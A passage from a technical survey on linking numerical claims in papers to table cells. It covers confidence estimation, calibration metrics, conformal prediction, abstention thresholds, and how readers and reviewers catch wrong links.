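Having a model verify its own answers never helped by more than 0.01. Using GPT-20B as the verifier helped the small models a lot, but the comparison doesn't include GPT-20B working alone, so the gain may come from GPT-20B being better at the task. With Qwen 235B on financial documents, verification by GPT-20B lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.71, partly because of overly strict judgments like the one about the credit facility.

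Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors that escape several checks is the product of the shares that each check misses. This holds only if the checks fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of wrong links would together miss 1%, but if both miss the same links, the share stays at 10%.

In the worst case, an error gets past all three checks. In the earlier example, a parser shifts the Test header over the Dev accuracy scores, and the text falsely claims a gain of 4.2 points of accuracy on the test set. The linked cells differ by 4.2 and their headers now read Test and Accuracy, so the recomputation, the header check and the restatement all support the claim. Someone would have to compare the parsed table with the original page to find the error.

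## Confidence estimates and when to withhold a link

The checks in the previous section can't catch every wrong link, so a tool still has to decide which links to show. It can give each link a confidence score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the link is to be right. The tool shows links that score above a threshold and hides the rest or sends them to a person. This works only if wrong links tend to score lower than right ones.

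### Choosing a threshold

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states the rule formally for a system that judges scientific claims. The system gives its verdict only if its confidence is at least a threshold τ. Raising τ lowers the coverage, the share of claims that get a verdict. It should also lower the risk, the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

That system splits a claim into conditions, scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one, and takes its confidence from the most clear-cut essential condition. This works well for false claims, because one contradicted condition is enough to refute a claim, but less well for links. If a claim reports gains in both F1 and accuracy, a clear match for F1 would give the whole link a high score even if the accuracy cells were a guess. Using the lowest score among the parts would be safer.

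The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong link does. Suppose a wrong link does four times as much harm as a right link does good. A link that is right with probability *p* is then worth showing if *p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.8. But a tool can use 0.8 as its threshold only if links that score 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a tool produces five links:

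| Link | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | no |
| 4 | 0.7 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | no |

The average confidence is 0.78, but only 60% of the links are correct, so the tool is overconfident by 18 points.

The Brier score measures the error link by link. In the notation of ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

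Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. The five links score 0.222, slightly better than the 0.25 that a tool would get by always giving 0.5.

Expected calibration error groups the links into bins by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of links in the bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. The error is 0.18 with two bins divided at 0.75, but 0.38 with ten bins of equal width, which put each confidence value in its own bin.

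AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct links above wrong ones. The three correct and two wrong links form six correct-wrong pairs, and the correct link has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the tool gave all five links a confidence of 0.6, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate right links from wrong ones. Subtracting 0.18 from every score in the table would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

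### Five ways to estimate confidence

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) compared five methods for estimating a model's confidence in its answers to questions about tables. Two ask the model to rate its own answer, and the other three measure how much the answer varies when the model answers repeatedly.

For stated confidence, the prompt asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. Dividing the number by 100 gives the score.

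P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt, "Is your answer correct?"

For self-consistency, the model answers the same question *N* times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Voss used five responses.

confidence = responses that give the most common answer / *N*

Semantic entropy uses the same responses but considers the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Voss grouped the short answers to table questions by matching their text after removing differences in formatting. If *p*ₖ is the share of responses in group *k*, then

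*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

confidence = 1 − *H* / log₂ *N*

Voss's own method measures agreement across table formats. The model receives the same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and answers once for each with the randomness turned off. The score is the share of formats for which the model gives its most common answer. The formats hold the same content, so a change in the answer suggests the model is reacting to how the table is written out.

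Suppose a model links the running claim five times. It chooses the Test F1 scores, 82.2 and 78.0, three times and the Dev accuracy scores, 86.0 and 81.8, twice. Self-consistency is 3/5, or 0.60. The entropy *H* is 0.971 and log₂ 5 is 2.322, so the semantic-entropy confidence is 1 − 0.971/2.322, or about 0.58. If the model chooses the Test F1 scores with three of the four formats, format agreement is 0.75. The methods use different scales, so each needs its own threshold.

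If the two dissenting responses had chosen different pairs of cells from each other, self-consistency would still be 0.60, but the semantic-entropy confidence would fall to 0.41. Format agreement is the coarsest of the three, because with four formats the score can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.

A tool that applies these methods to links also needs a rule for responses that agree only in part, such as one that returns 82.2 alone. The tool could score each cell by the share of responses that include it. A reader might then see that every response included 82.2 but only some included 78.0.

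### Results on table questions

These are Voss's results on WikiTableQuestions. The accuracy is for the answers that came with a stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.522 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.543 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.523 | 0.737 |
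| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.664 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.812 | 0.776 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors because it was nearly always close to 100%. Format agreement was much better at finding them, though Voss tested it with GPT-4o on only 500 questions. The paper lists 2,000 questions for GPT-4o's stated confidence, but its breakdown of the answers adds up to 495, so both scores may come from about 500 questions.

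Gemini is the exception, as its stated confidence ranked answers better than format agreement did. That confidence varied more and was clearly lower for wrong answers. Asking Gemini afterward whether its answer was correct, a method called P(True), did not have this advantage and reached an AUROC of only 0.507.

TableBench is harder, and the models answered only 27% to 43% of its 836 questions correctly. These are the AUROCs there:

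| Model | Stated | P(True) | Format agreement | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | – | – | – |

Measuring variation worked better than self-rating for every model that Voss tested with both methods, although format agreement's lead over stated confidence for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. Gemini's P(True) was worse than guessing because it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions without tables, where semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True).

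Voss says that format agreement matches the sampling methods, self-consistency and semantic entropy, with four responses instead of five. This holds for Llama on WikiTableQuestions, where the differences were small enough to be chance. On TableBench, both sampling methods clearly beat format agreement for Llama. Llama's most common answer was also right more often with sampling than with format agreement (80.4% versus 69.6% on WikiTableQuestions, and 42.5% versus 34.3% on TableBench). For Llama, at least, the fifth response seems worth generating. A tool that can generate nine responses could combine format agreement with self-consistency, which raised Llama's AUROC on WikiTableQuestions to 0.807, from 0.742 for self-consistency alone.

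### What a threshold achieves

Accuracy exceeded 85% when all four formats gave the same answer and fell below 40% when fewer than three agreed. A tool that requires full agreement would therefore avoid many errors, but up to 15% of the answers it showed could still be wrong. The threshold couldn't be made stricter, because full agreement is already the highest score.

With either sampling method, Llama reached 90% accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by answering about 73% of the questions. Without a threshold, about 80 of every 100 answers were right. A tool that applies the threshold shows 73 of those answers, about 66 of them right, and withholds 27, of which about 14 or 15 are also right. Format agreement reached only about 80% accuracy while answering 66% of the questions.

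Rescaling confidence scores doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. Voss applied standard corrections to Llama's stated confidence, which cut the binned calibration error from 0.315 to about 0.03 but left the AUROC at 0.518, because the corrections don't change how the answers rank by confidence. Adding information about the table and the question raised the AUROC to 0.619. The most useful signs of a likely error were a table with many rows and a question with words that call for an operation such as counting.

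Voss reports both a binned calibration error and a smooth one, which replaces the bins with weighted averages over nearby confidence values. The two aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o-mini's binned error is 0.300, almost exactly the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, but its smooth error is 0.638. Voss compares both versions with the same range of 0.10 to 0.15 from earlier work on ordinary text, so at least one comparison must mix the two measures.

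### Newer models

Voss's models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones state their confidence more accurately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about tables. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

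Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and its accuracy was 97.1%. Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its stated confidence averaged only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8%, and its accuracy was 84.3%. The questions were easy for most of the models, so these averages don't show whether stated confidence would identify the few wrong answers.

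### Confidence in cell links

All these results concern answers, but a tool that shows links needs a confidence score for the link itself. In ViTaB-A, Alqurnawi and colleagues measured this confidence in two ways. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the characters of a cell reference such as E7, compared with those for other cells. For verbal confidence, they used a second prompt to show the model the table, the question, the answer and the chosen cells, and asked it for one of six ratings from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain".

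Internal and verbal confidence both stayed moderate to high even though most of the links were wrong. On images, the small models chose the right cells about a third of the time, but their internal confidence averaged 71% and their verbal confidence 81%. On Markdown, they were right about a quarter of the time, with average internal confidence of 74% and verbal confidence of 65%. On JSON, almost none of the links were right, but internal confidence still averaged 57% and verbal confidence 49%. In one JSON test, Gemma 3 rated all its links "Very Certain", but only 0.6% of them were correct.

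Alqurnawi and colleagues measure how well confidence matches accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score. The averages for the different formats range from 0.50 to 0.62. A model that always gave a confidence of 50% would score at least 0.75, so on average the confidence estimates were worse than no information.

A poor Brier score doesn't prove that a threshold would fail, because the score reflects both overconfidence and poor ranking. The study gives no AUROC for links, which would measure ranking alone. If right links scored 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, the Brier score could be very poor, yet a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly. Still, nothing in the published figures suggests such a clean separation.

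### Sets of candidate cells

Instead of a single link with a score, a tool can return a set of candidate cells. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how large the set must be. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure, which looks like this for a claim with one correct cell:

1. People mark the correct cell for a number of calibration claims, say 99.
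2. For each claim, the program subtracts the model's probability for the correct cell from 1. A high result means the model gave the correct cell little weight.
3. For a target of 90%, the program takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new claim, the set includes every cell with a probability above 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the model assigned a probability of 0.45 to 82.2 and 0.35 to 83.5, the set would contain both cells. A reader could then compare their headers and choose the Test score.

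The procedure guarantees at least a 90% chance that the set contains the correct cell, however poor the model is, as long as the new claims come from the same kind of source as the calibration claims. The guarantee therefore does not extend to company accounts if the procedure was calibrated on computer science papers. It is also an average over all claims, so coverage (the chance that the set contains the correct cell) could be 98% for simple tables and 70% for tables with nested headers.

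A poor model meets the target by returning large sets. In ViTaB-A, the average set contained between 166 and 189 cells, depending on the model, prompt and format, and 77% to 90% of the sets contained a correct cell. A reader given that many candidates still has to search the table. Sets also don't indicate which of their members are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. People did benefit from conformal sets in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, but those sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 options.

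Alqurnawi and colleagues estimated a probability of zero for any cell that the model didn't name, which may be part of the problem. If the model often fails to name a correct cell, the cutoff has to fall to zero, and the set includes every cell.

A set also counted as covering the answer if it contained any one of the correct cells. For the running claim, a set with 82.2 but not 78.0 would count, although the subtraction needs both. Requiring all the correct cells would lower the reported coverage or make the sets even larger. A tool could still use set size as a warning and withhold any link whose set contains more than a few cells.

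### Limiting the share of wrong links

A similar method, conformal risk control, sets the threshold for withholding results. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied it in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The method limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and it counts a withheld answer as harmless. With a limit of 10%, a tool that withheld half its answers could therefore be wrong in 20% of those it showed.

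The guarantee also depends on correct labels for the calibration examples. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 10%, but based on two experts' judgments, the actual rate was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. The labels came from running each query on one database and checking whether it returned the expected result, which a wrong query can do by luck. Labeling calibration links by recomputing the claim would cause the same problem, because the wrong link to the Dev accuracy scores also gives 4.2.

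Even a perfect confidence score can't avoid withholding links if the model makes many errors. If a share μ of all links is wrong, and the tool may show at most a share α of wrong links among those it displays, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Liu and colleagues cite this bound from earlier work. TableTale resolved 24.6% of detected mentions incorrectly, so it would have to withhold at least 16% of its links to limit errors to 10% of the rest. For its complex tables, where 38% were wrong, the minimum would be 31%.

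*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest working example of withholding links. Its system links a question to the database tables and columns it refers to, which is simpler than finding single cells. The model's output probabilities did not distinguish right links from wrong ones, because they were close to 1 for both. The researchers instead trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect where its output first goes wrong.

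On BIRD, a set of difficult database questions, the model linked exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions without this system. With it, the model gave links for 68.1% of questions, and 98.9% of those were exactly right. The system withheld links for the other 31.9%, including 12.8% for which the model would have been right. By the formula above, a system with a perfect confidence score would have reached the same accuracy by withholding about 19%. A second filter cut unnecessary withholding to 2.2% of questions, but accuracy fell to 90.8%.

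This is far better than anything published for cell links, but the method needs labeled training examples and access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most leading models don't provide.

### Consistent misreadings

Methods based on agreement cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model always takes the first F1 column it finds, all five responses will link the running claim to the Dev scores, 83.5 and 80.0. Self-consistency and semantic entropy will then both give the wrong link a confidence of 1. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help with systematic errors like this.

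Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further responses all meant the same thing. For four models on two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing because it is always zero for a self-consistent error, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain.

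Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many that stayed the same. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may therefore be the kind that repeated sampling can't detect.

Changing the table's format might expose some consistent misreadings of headers. If the HTML version shows that Test covers the last two columns and the CSV version doesn't, the model may choose different cells for each. But this violates Voss's assumption that every format holds the same content. If Markdown, JSON and CSV all lost the outer header and led the model to the Dev scores, three of the four responses would agree on the wrong link, giving it a confidence of 0.75, and the correct response, from HTML, would be the outlier.

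Checking answers with a different model may work better. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. The detector found more of the self-consistent errors for every model they tested. But these questions had no tables. If a parser had damaged a table's headers, both models would probably make the same error.

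## What wrong links do to readers, and what human review can catch

Even a tool that shows only its highest-confidence links will show some wrong ones, and only the reader is left to catch them. Two experiments have measured how people use imperfect links to tables, but only the older one measured the effects of right and wrong links separately.

### Extra cells and missing cells

Kim and colleagues built a document reader around their 2018 pipeline and tested it on 14 people. Each trial showed an underlined sentence and a table, and the participant selected the cells that the sentence referred to. Everyone did 24 trials, 12 with the pipeline's highlights and 12 in an ordinary reader without them. The researchers left the pipeline's mistakes in. Of the 12 highlighted links, six were correct, four missed cells, one included extra cells, and one did both.

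| What participants saw | Correct selections | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.7% | 48.6 seconds |
| Highlights (all 12 links) | 73.1% | 37.5 seconds |
| – correct link | 78.1% | 32.8 seconds |
| – link that only missed cells | 76.8% | 32.9 seconds |
| – link with extra cells | 53.6% | 60.8 seconds |

The highlights helped overall, although half of them were faulty. Missing cells cost the participants almost nothing. Extra cells, which make a false-positive link, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points and nearly doubled the time. (The paper's introduction says people were "27.8% slower" than with missing cells, but the results give a difference of 27.8 seconds, or about 85%.)

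The researchers' explanation is that extra cells mislead readers, while missing cells only leave them some work to do. One participant preferred missing information because "I can always fill in the gaps". In the running example, if only 82.2 is highlighted, a reader can find the baseline's 78.0 one row up. But a reader who sees the Dev accuracy scores highlighted, 86.0 and 81.8, can subtract them, get the same 4.2-point difference, and stop looking.

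### How much two sentences can show

All 14 participants saw the same two sentences with extra cells, so the 53.6% is 15 correct selections in 28 trials. Given only the variation among participants, the true figure could be between about 33% and 75%, and other sentences might give a different result.

The two sentences may also just have been difficult for both people and software. Nobody attempted them without highlights, because the trials without highlights used a different set of 12 sentences. However, the pipeline also made errors on the four sentences with missing cells, and people handled those about as well as the ones it got right.

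The evidence on time is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Kim and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for the accuracy gap between extra and missing cells, but their test statistic (2.06, with 13 degrees of freedom) is significant at that level only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted that extra cells would do more harm.

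It's also less clear that a link with extra cells is worse than no link. Participants who saw extra cells highlighted were right slightly more often than those who saw no highlights (53.6% against 46.7%), but took 12 seconds longer. This comparison is rough because the sentences differed. The task also forced people to search the table, whereas somebody who is only reading the paper might glance at the highlighted cells and move on.

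### Why precision matters more than recall

Suppose a tool is unsure whether one cell belongs in a link. If it keeps the cell, readers will select the right cells 78.1% of the time if the cell is right and 53.6% of the time if it is wrong. If the tool drops the cell, the figures are 76.8% if the cell was right and 78.1% if it was wrong. Dropping a right cell therefore costs 1.3 points, and keeping a wrong one costs 24.5. The tool should drop the cell if the chance that it is wrong is more than

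1.3 / (1.3 + 24.5) ≈ 5%

The 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, so the 5% is very uncertain. But even if the true loss from a missing cell were 10 points, the threshold would be only 29%. In both cases the tool should leave out some cells that are probably right, accepting lower recall for higher precision.

Dropping doubtful cells works only if enough cells remain to guide the reader. A tool that drops every doubtful cell may leave a claim with no link, and people without highlights got fewer than half of the selections right.

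Missing cells can also mislead when a claim is about a ranking. If a paper says its model is the best of ten, and the link omits the one system that scored higher, the reader sees nine scores with the paper's model on top. The experiment couldn't detect this because it measured whether people found the right cells, not whether they believed a false claim. For rankings, it's probably safer to highlight the whole column of scores or none of it.

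### The TableTale study

Wang and colleagues tested TableTale on 24 master's and early doctoral students. Each student read one excerpt with TableTale and another with a simpler reader that also placed each table next to its paragraph but lacked TableTale's highlights, so the comparison measures the effect of the highlights rather than of having the table nearby. After each excerpt, the students explained four sentences aloud, pointed out the matching parts of the table and checked the numbers.

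Average reading time fell from 4 minutes 56 seconds to 4 minutes 12 seconds, or about 15%. Of the 96 tasks in each condition, the number left unanswered fell from 17 to none, and the number answered partially correctly fell from three to two. The share of fully correct answers therefore rose from 79% to 98%.

These results don't show what happens when a link is wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report how many links in the two excerpts were faulty, and they graded answers only as correct, partially correct or unanswered. The links may have been unusually good, or the students may have noticed the bad ones. The students also knew they would have to explain the sentences, which gave them a reason to look closely.

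In ordinary reading, people often don't check at all. Four of the students said they usually skip passages full of data. Two said they examine results carefully when reviewing a paper but tend not to when reading for their own research. In the earlier interviews, one researcher cared less about the exact number than about why a method did better. Some readers did want to check, including a student who said, "whenever I see numbers, I want to verify their source and accuracy".

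Links may change these habits. One user of the 2018 reader would "usually trust the text and not read the table too carefully", but looked back and forth between the two when the tool highlighted cells. Several TableTale users became more willing to read passages they would have skipped. This makes wrong links matter more, because people who wouldn't otherwise have opened the table will look at the highlighted cells.

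### SymGen: references in place of numbers

A model can also create links while it writes the text. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe a method called SymGen:

1. The model receives the table as JSON, in which every value has a field name.
2. It writes its text with field names in place of the values. For the running claim, it would write `ours.test.f1 - baseline.test.f1` where the text should say 4.2.
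3. A program looks up the values, does any calculation and inserts the result. It keeps the reference, so a reader who hovers over the number can see where it came from.

In a variant, the model first writes ordinary text and then converts it into text with references. This is closer to linking an existing claim, but the researchers found it unreliable with GPT-3.5 and used it only with GPT-4.

SymGen prevents misquotes because a program copies the values, but it can't prevent wrong references. If the model wrongly wrote `ours.dev.f1`, the program would insert 83.5, the Dev score. The words around a number can also be wrong, such as "beats" when our model lost.

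Wrong references were rare in the researchers' own test. Three of the researchers checked whether each reference in 20 summaries of basketball games fit its context, and judged 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. A simple program that searched the text for every value in the table got only 35.4% and 46.1% right, presumably because the same number appears in many places in basketball statistics. SymGen's task is easier than linking somebody else's sentence, because the model selects the cell as it writes and doesn't have to infer what an author meant, and because the field names spell out the full header path.

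In a separate experiment, 60 people judged whether game summaries matched the table. Each saw two summaries with references and two without. The researchers put an error in about half the summaries by replacing one reference with another whose value was within 2 of the original. With references, people took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding the errors.

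The experiment gives no sign that references help people catch mistakes, though with at most 120 judgments in each condition, it could have missed a difference of around ten percentage points in either direction. The result is surprising because readers can see such an error by checking the reference. In one of the practice examples, the text says that Stephen Curry scored 38 points when he scored 37, and hovering over the 38 shows that it is his team's three-point shooting percentage.

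Real mistakes might be harder to catch than these random replacements, which can produce obvious mismatches. A model is more likely to confuse similar fields, such as Dev F1 and Test F1. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article about the project from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, acknowledges that the model could cite the wrong variable and the person checking might not notice.

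### Trust in citations and highlights

Several newer experiments have tested whether links make people too trusting. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although this may partly be because distrustful people check more. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large randomized experiment on a representative US sample, in which links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when they were incorrect or made up.

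Both experiments measured trust, not whether people caught errors. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the latter in *HoT*, where models highlighted the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. The highlights cut the time people needed to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and made them better at recognizing right answers, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones.

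An overall accuracy figure can hide this effect. Suppose 80% of a tool's answers are right, and highlights make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. People then do 10 points better on the right answers and 10 points worse on the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rises by 6 points even though they catch fewer errors.

What a tool shows people affects how well they catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third received a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

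The passages and the explanations both saved time. People with passages judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors, even though some explanations of wrong answers stated that the answer was wrong. There was some evidence that the problem was worse for complex answers.

A highlighted cell is like a retrieved passage because it shows readers the source and lets them judge the claim themselves. If a tool adds a sentence explaining why the cells support the claim, its output becomes more like the third group's explanations. Showing the header path next to each highlighted cell seems safer, since the headers come from the table rather than the model's reasoning.

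### When a link exposes an error

Links can also make errors much easier to find. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave people medical notes with summaries by GPT-4, some of which contained real hallucinations. With links from phrases in the summary to passages in the note, people answered 70% of the questions about the faulty summaries correctly, compared with 12.5% without links. They also took 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. People without links were about as confident in their answers as people with them, even though they got most of these questions wrong.

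The difference from the *HoT* result probably lies in where the links lead. In one example from the medical notes, the summary says the doctor requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage says the patient's high blood pressure is stable and treatment should continue. The link therefore leads to evidence that the summary is wrong. In *HoT*, the highlights lead back to facts in the question, which may be correct even when the reasoning from them is not.

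So links to tables help readers catch false claims only if they point to the right cells. The wrong cells can seem to confirm a mistake, as in the earlier example of a false gain of 5.5 points. Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that a wrong link could make a summary seem more accurate than it is.

People look at evidence when checking is their task. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment on fact-checking with AI, and the thesis that includes it, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), summarizes the results. In the experiment, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants who said they relied more on the AI system tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence. Readers like those in the TableTale interviews check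 far less, so such experiments probably overstate how many wrong links people would catch in everyday use.

In *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links*, Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2026) studied people reading a paper with AI-generated links between its text and figures. Some readers spontaneously used links to related passages to verify the AI's descriptions of the figures. In a later test with 18 students, those who had the links did better on a quiz, with no evidence that they took longer. The researchers didn't test what happens when the links are wrong.

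### Reviewing every link

If readers can't be relied on to catch wrong links, someone can review the links before readers see them. Irons and colleagues note that professional policies increasingly make users responsible for the accuracy of AI output, following well-publicized cases of misconduct involving AI tools in law. Similar cases in which a misread table led to a published error are hard to find, perhaps because people who write corrections seldom explain how the wrong number got into the text.

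Reviewing every link is slow but feasible. Kambhamettu and colleagues had medical experts check summaries of about 150 words, including their links, against notes of about 300 words, which took 10 to 25 minutes per summary. The ten notes in their accuracy check had 159 links, so the experts spent very roughly 40 to 95 seconds per link. The paragraphs that Wang and colleagues collected had about 24 mentions per paper, which would take 15 to 37 minutes to review at the same speed. TableTale stores its links, so one review would serve everyone who later opened the paper in the tool.

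The 2018 experiment gives an idea of how well one untrained reviewer would do, since participants received a suggested link and returned their own selection. They corrected about half of the links with extra cells and three quarters of the links with missing cells. But they also turned 22% of the correct links into incorrect ones. If *c* is the share of links that are right before the review, and all the others have extra cells, the share that is right afterward is

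0.781*c* + 0.536(1 − *c*)

This is higher than *c* only if *c* is below about 71%. If all the faulty links have missing cells instead, the limit is about 78%. A single reviewer like these would therefore improve a poor set of links but could make a good one slightly worse.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for trained reviewers. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been disagreements about which cells count, such as whether to include headers. Clear rules and discussion help with such disagreements. To create the reference links, two members of Kim's team marked the cells separately and then settled every difference. A third member challenged the results until all three agreed.

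A reviewer who checks only the existing links will also miss any mentions the model failed to link. To catch those, the reviewer has to read the text too. But readers seem to cope better with missing links than with wrong ones.

### Reviewing only doubtful links

Reviewing only low-confidence links takes less work than reviewing them all. In Voss's tests with Llama 3.3 70B, a person who reviewed only the 27% of answers with the lowest confidence would have seen more than 60% of the errors. Confidence scores for cell links have so far been much worse than those in Voss's tests, so this approach would probably save less work there.

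The other errors would never reach the reviewer, including any misreading that the model makes consistently. One remedy is to also review a random sample of the high-confidence links. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 60, the tool's developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of high-confidence links are wrong. If the reviewer finds the same kind of error several times, such as Dev scores in place of Test scores, the developers can search all the links for it.

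A tool could also leave doubtful links in place and mark them, but readers may then think the unmarked ones are safer than they are. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies in online texts. One participant pointed out that people might assume the unhighlighted text was fine. SymGen's highlights instead mark the parts that come from the data, and readers are supposed to check the rest. Someone who used both kinds of tool could easily confuse what the highlights mean. Hiding doubtful links until somebody has reviewed them avoids this problem.

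### Combining several reviewers

Several people can review the same link, and software can combine their answers. The crowd workers' combined answers got 71.2% of references right, compared with 46.7% for individuals who worked without highlights in the 2018 experiment. The sentences and tasks differed, so combining answers may account for only part of the gap.

The crowd's mistakes were also mostly of the more harmful kind. Their combined links had only extra cells in 18.8% of cases, only missing cells in 8.6%, and both in 1.4%. The way the software combines the answers can change this balance. Suppose three people review the running claim. One selects 82.2 and 78.0, another selects those two and 84.9, and the third selects only 82.2.

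| Rule for keeping a cell | Resulting link | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone selected it | 82.2, 78.0, 84.9 | extra cell |
| At least two people selected it | 82.2, 78.0 | none |
| All three selected it | 82.2 | missing cell |

Since extra cells seem to do more harm, a majority rule is a sensible minimum, and unanimity may be better when a wrong link would have serious consequences.

Reviewers should ideally select their cells before they see the model's link. Otherwise a convincing wrong link could mislead all three, and their agreement would be little evidence that the link is correct. This takes longer, since people needed 11 more seconds per sentence without highlights. Using several independent reviewers therefore makes most sense for a paper's main claims or for documents such as medical guidelines, with a single reviewer elsewhere.

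### Showing what kind of support a link gives

A tool could also help readers decide which links to check themselves. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that labeling an answer "supported" isn't enough, because readers may then not ask how the source supports it. In their example, they asked four commercial AI systems for the revenue of a company whose report gives total revenue as $847.2 million. One repeated the figure, another gave it in the report's own words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth reworded the sentence, assuming that "revenue" meant "total revenue". The report supports all four answers, but the last depends on an assumption that a reader might want to question.

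They propose that interfaces distinguish between quotations, paraphrases, deductions, and deductions that depend on an assumption. For links to tables, the labels might look like this:

| Label | Example | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "82.2" | the headers |
| Rounded | "about 82" | the headers and the rounding |
| Calculated | "4.2 points" | the headers of both cells and the formula |
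| Ranked | "the best model" | whether the link includes every competitor |
| Interpreted | "far better" | whether the difference justifies the wording |

Once software has the cells and the formula, it could assign the first three labels without a language model, because it only has to compare numbers. Identifying rankings and interpretations would usually require a model, which could get them wrong. A tool could also have a label for cells that contradict the claim. Sarkar and colleagues mention an existing interface that marks each piece of evidence as supporting or contradicting a statement.

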